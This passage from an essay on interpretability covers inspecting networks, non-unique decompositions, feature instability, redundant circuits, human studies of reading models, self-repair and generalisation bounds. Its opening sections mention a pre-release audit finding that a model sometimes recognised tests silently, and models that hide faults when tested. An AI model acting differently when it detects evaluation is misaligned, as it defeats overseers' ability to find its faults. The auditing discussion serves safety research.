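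Someone who examines only part of a network can find things that aren't there, and can also miss things. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a method that illustrates the first risk. One language model turns a list of activations into a short text, and another tries to recover the activations from the text alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these texts indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

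However, training rewards the pair for recovering the activations, not for writing true descriptions. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the describing model can invent the thoughts it reports. It also argues that researchers who judge their tools only by results will keep whatever scores well, even if it gives them no understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which answers the objection well for those cases but not for new descriptions that nobody has checked.

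Overlooked faults are harder to deal with. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a serious hidden fault, and an inspection finds 5 of these faults without raising any false alarms. Of the 95 models that pass, 5 still have a fault, so a pass lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 5.3%. If the inspection found 9 of the 10 faults, a pass would lower it to 1.1%. The assurance an inspection gives depends on the share of faults it finds, and nobody knows this share for faults that arise by accident.

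Researchers can estimate how well a method finds faults by planting some on purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with their tool did better than the baselines on a benchmark where agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good result on the benchmark is only a rough guide to how well a method finds accidental faults.

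Defenders of partial inspection can also answer that it doesn't have to catch every fault, because developers can combine it with tests. If tests also found half of the faults, independently of the inspection, only 2.5 of the 10 faults would escape both, and a model that passed both would have a 2.7% chance of having a fault. Independence is plausible for a model that hides its faults only when it recognises a test, since an inspection may reveal that recognition, but it is less plausible for a fault that only a rare input triggers. Tools that read activations can only examine a model while it processes some input, so they will also miss the fault if no tester thinks of the input that triggers it.

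## Whether a model divides into parts in only one way

Rudin argues for readable models and Cammarata for readable neurons, and both assume that a model has definite parts for people to read. If people can split the same model in several equally valid ways, the meaning of a part depends to some extent on the method that produced it. An expert who approves every part has then approved only one description of the model. Someone who relies on tests or proofs needn't worry about this, because dividing the model differently doesn't change its output.

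### A weight that changes sign

Lipton warned that the weights of a linear model can be fragile in this way, and gave the example of flu risk and vaccination. Suppose vaccination lowers everybody's risk of flu by 4 percentage points, and most of the people who get vaccinated are old:

| | Vaccinated | Their flu risk | Unvaccinated | Their flu risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 800 | 12% | 200 | 16% |
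| Younger | 200 | 2% | 800 | 6% |

A linear model with both inputs fits these figures exactly. It starts at 6%, adds 10 points for people over 65, and subtracts 4 for vaccination. Overall, 100 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 80 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people. Without the age column, the best model therefore starts at 8% and adds 2 points for vaccination, so the weight on vaccination changes from −4 to +2.

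Both weights are correct. The first compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group, while the second compares all vaccinated people with everyone else. Neither should be read as "the effect of vaccination" without checking which other inputs the model has. But these weights come from two different models, and a reader who knows the inputs can work out what each weight compares. Additive models with pair terms pose a harder problem, because a single model can be divided into parts in several ways.

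### One function, several sets of curves

A door opens only if both of its locks are open. Let x₁ be 1 if the first lock is open and 0 if it isn't, and likewise x₂ for the second. The door opens when x₁x₂ = 1. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use this function to show that an additive model's terms can be ambiguous, because

x₁x₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

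The last product equals x₁x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.25, and everything in it except x₁x₂ cancels against the other terms.

On the left, the function is a pure interaction. The curve for each lock is flat, so a reader would conclude that neither lock has any effect of its own. On the right, each lock has a curve:

| Lock 1 | Lock 2 | Baseline | Lock 1 curve | Lock 2 curve | Pair term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
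| locked | locked | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| locked | open | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| open | locked | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| open | open | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the two separate effects each account for a third of the variation in the output, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third.

There are infinitely many other splits, since for any numbers a and b

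x₁x₂ = −ab + bx₁ + ax₂ + (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b)

With b = −1, the curve for the first lock slopes downwards, as if opening it made the door less likely to open. The pair term offsets this, so the predictions are still correct for every combination.

The choice of split also affects what happens when a developer repairs a model by deleting a term, as Caruana and colleagues suggested doing with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. If the curve for lock 1 is flat, deleting it changes nothing. In the version in the table, deleting it changes the output for two open locks from 1 to 0.75. Deleting a term can therefore leave part of the unwanted pattern in a pair term, or remove more than the developer intended.

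Statisticians choose one split by imposing the conditions of the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Each curve must average zero, and each pair term must average zero along every row and column of its grid. The pair term then contains only what the single curves cannot express.

Lengerich and colleagues give a simple procedure for this, which they call purification. In the door example, the pair grid starts with a row of 0 and 0 for when lock 1 is locked, and a row of 0 and 1 for when it is open. The procedure subtracts each row's average, 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, from that row and adds it to the curve for lock 1. It does the same with the columns and the curve for lock 2, then moves the average of each curve into the baseline. This produces the split in the table without changing any prediction.

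### Correlated inputs

The table assumed that the locks are independent. Suppose instead that the owner usually turns both, so that they match 90% of the time, half of those times open and half locked. The averages must now count each combination as often as it occurs, and the same function splits differently:

| | Independent locks | Locks that usually match |
|---|---|---|
| Pair term when the locks match | +0.25 | +0.05 |
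| Pair term when they differ | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Share of variation from the pair term | 33% | 9% |

The door still works the same way, but the importance of the interaction has fallen by almost three quarters. Similarly, a hospital that applied the same model to a different population could get different curves, even though the model's prediction for any given patient would not change.

Correlation between inputs also weakens the conditions that the terms must meet. When the inputs are independent, all the terms are uncorrelated with one another, which is the condition that *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) gives for a unique interpretation. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) states the usual condition for correlated inputs: a pair term must be uncorrelated with the curves of its own two inputs, but those curves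 may be correlated with each other. For the locks that usually match, each curve accounts for about 25% of the variation by itself. Another 40% comes from the two curves rising and falling together, and the conditions do not assign it to either lock. If the locks always matched, the split would no longer be unique, because the data could not show which lock mattered.

Developers also have to estimate how common each combination is, which is difficult for rare ones. Lengerich and colleagues tried treating all combinations as equally common, using their frequency in the training data, and mixing the two estimates. The choice of estimate sometimes changed the curves dramatically.

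### Curves that different algorithms learn

The same researchers compared the curves that several algorithms learned from the same data. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers trained boosted trees with one split each, which give an additive model without pair terms, and boosted trees with two levels of splits, which add pair terms. They also used the algorithm behind the explainable boosting machine, with and without pair terms.

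Many of the effects that the one-split trees learned had the opposite sign from those of the other models. Purification brought the two-level trees much closer to the explainable boosting machine, but it can't change the one-split trees, which have no pair terms from which to move effects into their curves. They had therefore learned a different function. An auditor who asks whether a risk score treats some group worse could get opposite answers from two readable additive models.

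On records of intensive-care patients, purification hardly changed the explainable boosting machine's curve for age. The algorithm fits its single-feature curves before its pair terms, which leaves less for purification to move from the pair terms into the curves. But the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pair terms, changed significantly. Its shape near a value of 50 depended on how the data distribution was estimated.

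An additive model can be split correctly in more than one way, but this problem is manageable. Developers can state the conditions and the data distribution they used for their split. Anyone can then recompute the same split from the same model and know what each curve means.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Researchers have not agreed on conditions under which a neural network divides into parts in only one way. Many have used sparse autoencoders to find the parts, but the loss of a sparse autoencoder isn't convex, so the features it learns can depend on the seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. If runs with different seeds found the same features, that would be evidence that the features belong to the network.

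In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They matched the features one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

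Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could therefore miss an interpretable feature by chance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, that they trained on a layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Switching off unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features because these are active less often. Descriptions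 of unstable features mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often stood for phrases and broader meanings.

Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of the space of activations in every run, but each run divided that region into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, while directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This suggests that the region is a property of the network while the individual features within it depend on the run, although it doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

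Agreement also depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 features per token, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256. In the GPT-2 study, 81% of features were stable in an older design that penalises active features, but that design explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. More training improved stability at first, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

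Larger autoencoders also tend to split features into finer ones. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier findings in which several specific features replaced one general feature. A general feature can also develop gaps, as when one for words that begin with L stops responding to "lion" because a separate feature now represents that word. In Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, agreement between seeds fell as the autoencoders grew. These results give no sign of a size at which the list of features stops changing, though they can't rule one out. The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues was more stable in this respect, because the number of subcomponents it used hardly changed when they made more available.

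### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces one behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that each circuit's neurons could be computing, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

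For example, a network could determine whether exactly one of two switches is up by checking that at least one is up and that not both are. It could also check whether the first is up and the second down, or the reverse. The two methods always give the same answer but take different steps to reach it. When both switches are up, "at least one is up" and "both are up" are true in the first method, while both statements in the second are false.

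The median number of interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to about 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. These counts probably overstate the problem, because a circuit can include neurons that contribute nothing, and two switches give only four cases that could tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues reply that choosing the smallest circuit still doesn't leave a single explanation. But networks that learned several rules at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four rules, so a more demanding task does narrow the choice.

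Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit preferred the right name every time. The two circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

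Twenty searches without the penalty shared only 20 connections, or 0.3% of the connections that any of them used. This measure is strict, because a connection that each search picks with a probability of 80% has only a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. The few shared connections also had a large effect on accuracy. Three of them, with everything else removed, gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing all three from circuits already found lowered their average accuracy to 52%, about chance. Searches that had to avoid all three found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time.

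Chen and colleagues argue that even these three aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, and searches without them succeeded once the researchers split the sentences into two patterns by the order of the names. But removing any two lowered the full model's accuracy to about 31%. The results rule out a unique circuit, but they fit a small core with many interchangeable additions at least as well as no core at all.

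A stricter requirement made the circuits more alike here too. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits for this task was 6% when they only had to choose the right name. It rose to 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model repeats an earlier sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to follow two separate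 rules.

Other differences between circuits may be real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for one variant of a task could work poorly on examples of another variant. Overlap between circuits also depends on the size of the units that researchers count. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task.

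### Keeping the parts that recur

One response is to train several times and keep only what recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and used those that recurred most often as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After brief further training, this autoencoder explained about as much of the variation as an ordinary one. Many runs may not be necessary, since *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicted which features were stable from statistics of a single run, with an AUC of 0.869. For circuits, Makou and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the connections that most searches select.

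Checking whether features recur helps filter out those that arise by chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features, so researchers have to measure reproducibility separately.

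But a feature can also recur because every run uses the same loss, which can favour a combination of features that the network never treats as a unit. Selecting stable features also tends to discard rare ones, which an auditor looking for a rare fault might need. In the GPT-2 study, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

### Whether a network has parts of its own

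Cammarata argues that researchers don't have to choose the parts, because the network's own neurons are the parts. There is a mathematical reason to treat neurons differently from other directions. If two neurons with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, have weighted sums of 1 and −1, their outputs are 1 and 0. The same point can be described using axes at 45 degrees to the original ones, where its coordinates are 0 and 1.41. ReLU leaves these coordinates unchanged, so converting them back to the original axes gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The network's calculation therefore depends on the original axes, whereas a purely linear step would work equally well with any others.

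Shone and Dunlap add evidence that neurons in different layers share a common set of directions. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. If neurons do share these directions, people can compare them throughout a model without a separate dictionary for each layer.

However, readable neurons don't guarantee a unique explanation of an answer. In one of Cammarata's examples, removing 18 neurons made the model Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about the villain of *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. Yavuz tested about ten similar questions in each of three smaller models. For each question in each model, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from an easier question whose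 answer was "Simba" or its equivalent, then repeated this with all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the other answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the model's preference. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results. Even if the neurons are the network's own parts, there can be several equally good answers as to which of them produced an output.

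Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar argument for weights. Unlike an autoencoder's features, the components of a parameter decomposition add up to the network's own weights. But a matrix can be written as a sum in many ways, and the method selects one based on which parts the model needs on its training text. Other text could lead to a different split, just as the split of the door's function depended on how often the locks matched. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one must first accept that large networks have any true underlying mechanisms.

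### When several descriptions do no harm

A third reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different basic quantities but predict the same results. One could likewise accept any explanation that lets people predict and control a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined, so people can reject bad explanations even if several good ones remain.

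The best way to divide a model into parts may depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but usually worse than trained classifiers for detecting harmful text.

The reply works best for additive models. Every split of the door's function gives the same output for every input, so the splits differ only in what a term means and what happens if someone deletes it. But for circuits and autoencoder features, researchers have shown only that they reproduce the model on the inputs tested. Two circuits that give the same outputs on 1,000 sentences might give different outputs on the next, and then at most one of them describes what the model does there.

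An experiment could therefore decide between the replies. Researchers would take two descriptions that fit a model equally well, find new inputs or edits for which they predict different outputs, and run the model. If descriptions based on neurons or weights were consistently more accurate, that would support the view that one set of parts is privileged. If recurring features predicted the effects of edits better than equally common features that don't recur, selecting stable parts would be justified. If the descriptions never disagreed, even on unusual inputs, the choice between them would be a matter of convenience. The result would be worst for decomposability if different descriptions were more accurate on different inputs and nobody could tell in advance which one to trust. The transfer tests by Makou and colleagues are a step towards such an experiment. They favour the view that differences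 between circuits can be harmless, but they cover only copying and a simple rule of grammar.

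## Whether understanding the parts means understanding the whole

Even if researchers have settled on one way to divide a model and have explained every part correctly, a person who knows these explanations may still be unable to predict what the model will do or notice when it goes wrong, just as someone who knows how every chess piece moves can't predict how a game will end. The hope behind decomposability is that understanding the parts will make both possible.

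### When the parts are enough

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) described nearly decomposable systems, for which understanding the parts does mean understanding the whole. The interactions between subsystems in such a system are weak compared with the interactions inside them. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within a room even out in hours, while the differences between rooms take days.

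During the first hours, one can predict a room's temperatures while ignoring the other rooms. Over the following days the rooms affect one another, but only their average temperatures matter, so one thermometer per room is enough. In general, each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only through their aggregate behavior.

Lipton's decomposability requires that each part have an intuitive explanation, whereas near-decomposability requires that the parts affect one another only weakly. An additive model with readable inputs has both properties. The height of one curve never depends on another curve, and the reader only has to add the heights. In a deep network, each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so a part with a clear function can still act differently when another part changes.

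Simon also suggested that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our understanding. If so, the systems that people have explained are a biased sample. Similarly, the neural network behaviours that researchers have explained may be the ones that happen to separate neatly from the rest.

### How errors in the descriptions combine

Descriptions of a network's parts are never perfect. Suppose a prediction depends on 100 parts, and each description is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

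| Parts that matter for the prediction | All right, if each is right 99% of the time | All right, if each is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 205 | 13% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The third row uses the average number of subcomponents that mattered for a token in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

This result depends heavily on the descriptions failing independently. If all 100 fail on the same inputs, such as texts in an unfamiliar language, they are all right 99% of the time. If no two ever fail together, exactly one is wrong on every input, so they are never all right. One can therefore infer very little about the accuracy of the whole set from the accuracy of single descriptions.

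A wrong description of one part may do little harm, depending on how the parts combine. Suppose a reader overestimates each of 100 positive quantities by 1%. If the model adds them, the total is 1% too high, but if it multiplies them, the product is about 170% too high. Transformers do both, since layers add to the residual stream and many neurons multiply one sum by another.

Checking small groups of parts also helps. Simon tells a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance that the phone rings and the unfinished assembly falls apart. The watchmaker who builds each watch in one go succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The other builds stable units of ten parts, succeeding in about nine in ten attempts, and then combines the units. Researchers can test ten descriptions together and correct them before using them to explain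 anything larger. But a group's test result holds for the whole network only if the rest of the network affects the group weakly or in a known way.

### People who can see the weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the inference on people. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two inputs:

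price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another model used eight features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which, with one exception, both models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see two weights did best, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations according to the published test statistics, a large effect. Those who could see eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw none. Both versions of the model are decomposable in Lipton's sense, but seeing the weights helped people predict only the smaller one's output.

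Being able to predict the model's output didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw a model's two weights strayed as far from its predictions as participants whose model had eight hidden weights. On average, both groups would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The most important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula's price is $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula adds as much for the third bathroom as for the first. Participants corrected this mistake less if they were shown the weights. The difference was about $37,000, or 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 standard deviations in the second experiment, which used prices a tenth as high.

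Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate of each price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

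Each weight is a reasonable average on its own, but the model has no term for the number of bathrooms relative to bedrooms. To see the fault, a reader has to notice that this term is missing. The researchers did notice, and they used the large weight on bathrooms to work out which apartments would mislead the model. They write that this would have been harder with a black box.

Reading the parts can therefore reveal a fault to experts who are looking for one and have time to think. That supports Rudin's proposal that experts read a model before anyone relies on it, but not showing the weights to everyone who uses the model and expecting them to catch its mistakes. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, and doctors or judges might do better in their own fields.

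### Data scientists reading additive models

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested 11 data scientists using a model that predicted from census records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Six received the curves of an additive model, and the other five received plots from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction of an opaque model among its inputs. Two of the researchers, Nori and Caruana, had helped develop the kind of additive model used in the study.

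The task contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless developers do when values are missing. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant who saw the spike in an additive model's age curve didn't know why it was there but decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

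In a survey that followed, 197 data scientists were asked what the axes of the plots meant. For plots of a single input, only 1.9% accurately described the axis that shows the input's contribution, 7.5% were partly right, and 43% only repeated the axis label. The 1.9% figure probably understates how many people could use the plots, because someone who writes only "score" may still know that a higher curve means a higher predicted income. But 48% misunderstood the axis, often taking the contribution for the model's prediction.

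About half of the participants saw plots with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants considered the model ready.

Some of the results favour additive models. People read these models' plots more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, and were more suspicious of the rearranged version. Participants who read the plots accurately were also less willing to deploy the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast by observing and interviewing 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and cared more about efficiency.

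A model can therefore meet Lipton's definition even if most of its readers misunderstand it. Medical knowledge helped doctors see that the asthma curve in the pneumonia model was wrong, but a data scientist who sees a spike at age 38 has to suspect the data without such help.

### Running a network on its descriptions

Researchers can test whether descriptions of a network's parts together explain the whole network without asking a person to combine them. They can extend the simulation test for single neurons to many parts, replacing all the real activations with ones that a language model predicts from the descriptions. If the descriptions contain what matters, the network should work almost as well as before.

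Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They replaced the layer with a transcoder that had 32,768 features, 32 of them active on any token, and used a language model to write a one-sentence description of each feature. They then gave Llama 3 8B each description with a passage of text and prompted it to rate how active the feature should be on the last token. Finally, they rescaled these ratings to match how often and how strongly each feature is normally active.

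The transcoder alone raised the network's loss to that of a Pythia model trained on only 25% of the data. When the researchers replaced all the activations with predictions from the descriptions, the loss matched that of a model trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Using all 32,768 descriptions was about as bad as removing the layer's output altogether, but it was better than removal when the researchers fitted the rescaling to the true activations on the test passages. Paulo and Belrose expect a similar gain from more calibration data but lacked the resources to check.

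False positives were the main problem, because so few features are active at once. Even a reader that correctly recognised 99% of the 32,736 inactive features would switch on about 327 of them, roughly ten times the number that are active. The actual reader recognised about 80%, which gives more than 6,500 false positives. Rescaling removed many of them, but it also switched off features that should have been active.

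Tigges and colleagues got much better scores for their descriptions of neurons, but they replaced one neuron at a time while the rest of the network ran normally. Errors that hardly matter individually can obscure the signal when thousands occur together. Today's language models also write more detailed descriptions than the single sentences in the 2025 experiment and would be better at reading them, so a new attempt might do much better.

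### Parts that make up for one another

Deleting a term from an additive model leaves the other terms unchanged. But in a neural network, later parts use the outputs of earlier parts, so removing one part can change what later parts compute.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. Such a model gives every possible next token a score before it computes probabilities, and each layer contributes directly to that score. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different statement, then compared the fall in the top token's score with the layer's direct contribution. The effect was strongest when they replaced the output of a middle layer, where later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. If such a layer contributed 2 points, replacing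 its output would lower the score by only about 0.6.

A researcher who judges parts by the effect of removing them would underrate such a layer. But McGrath and colleagues also found that removing an attention layer usually affected only a few later layers, which suggests that at least most layers interact weakly, as near-decomposability requires.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right token's score rose after they removed a head that had supported it. Possibly 30% of the effect came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so normalisation enlarges what is left. If the other parts contribute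 15 to the right token's score, enlarging their contributions by 2% adds 0.3, even though no part has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all compensation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one, and that it is at work before anybody removes anything. Suppose part A adds 5 to a score, and removing A lowers the score by only 2. There are at least two possible reasons:

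- Part B is a counterweight that always subtracts 60% of what A adds. The score is 5 − 3 = 2 with A and 0 without it.
- Part B is a backup that adds nothing while A is active and 3 when A is silent. The score is 5 with A and 3 without it.

Switching A off lowers the score by 2 with either the counterweight or a backup that stays inactive until A is completely off, so it can't distinguish the two. Halving A can, because the score then falls by 1 with the counterweight and by 2.5 with the backup.

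Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly; 52 counteracted the change and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the components' effects at settings in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

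This is good evidence that counterweights exist, but it doesn't show that they explain all compensation. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but this doesn't refute the larger share that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text.

If compensation is usually a fixed coupling, a network is easier to understand than the older results suggested. A measure computed from the weights alone even partly predicts the strength of the coupling, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the reader then needs to know the couplings as well as the parts. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, and the 9,972 subcomponents of the small decomposed model form almost 50 million. Most of these couplings may be negligible, but someone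 still has to determine which ones are.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents an automated search for attention heads that compensate when the main ones are missing. In GPT-2, on the task of choosing the right name, adding the eight highest-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit restored a missing response to ablation. The incomplete circuit could describe how the network normally operates but fail to predict how the network would behave after someone changed it. Anyone who hopes to repair a network by removing a harmful part therefore needs a description that includes the compensating heads.

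### Letting a program combine the descriptions

One reply is that programs could combine the parts instead of people. Simon attributed the difficulty of systems with strong interactions to the limits of human memory and computation, and programs have far more memory and computing power. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and they could also keep track of millions of couplings. Eight weights wouldn't overwhelm these agents the way they overwhelmed participants in the apartment experiments.

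This is a good answer to the objection that the list of parts is too long, but not to the objection that the descriptions are inaccurate. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, a program combined the descriptions, and the result was still poor. The experiment also required 327 million ratings to cover only one token in each of 10,000 passages, for one layer of a small model. A program could avoid the errors by calculating with the exact weights instead, but then it would be running the network, which anyone with a copy can do without explaining any of the parts.

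A program would be more useful if it found a shorter description of the whole, like the single thermometer reading per room in Simon's building. The description would have to be brief enough for a person to read and accurate enough to predict new behaviour. As Simon pointed out, such a description may not always exist, because a structure with no redundancy has no description simpler than itself.

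Readers of such a summary would also have to trust the automated analyst that wrote it, which is likely to be another model that nobody fully understands. This matters less when the analyst's claims are easy to check. If it reports that the price model overvalues one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms, anyone can enter the details of such an apartment into the model and check the price it predicts. But a few trials can't confirm a report that the model has no other serious faults, so readers would need either a proof or a good reason to trust the analyst.

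The reader would understand the model in a limited sense. They could predict some of its behaviour and test those predictions, but couldn't derive the behaviour from the model's parts. That may be enough for many decisions. In the apartment experiments, the warning message helped people correct the model without explaining any of its weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognise unusual cases and give such warnings automatically.

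## Whether a guarantee about training covers a single input

Someone who can't derive a model's behaviour from its parts might still trust the model because a sound procedure produced it. Convergence theorems partly support this trust, since they show that training finds the best fit to its examples. They don't show that the output for a particular patient is right, which is what that patient cares about.

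### What a generalisation bound limits

Between the two lies a claim about new data in general. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In the simplest version, the developers fix a list of N candidate models before they see any data, and training picks one of them. The n training examples and all future cases come independently from the same source, and the error on each case lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the list satisfies

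average error on new data ≤ average error on training data + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

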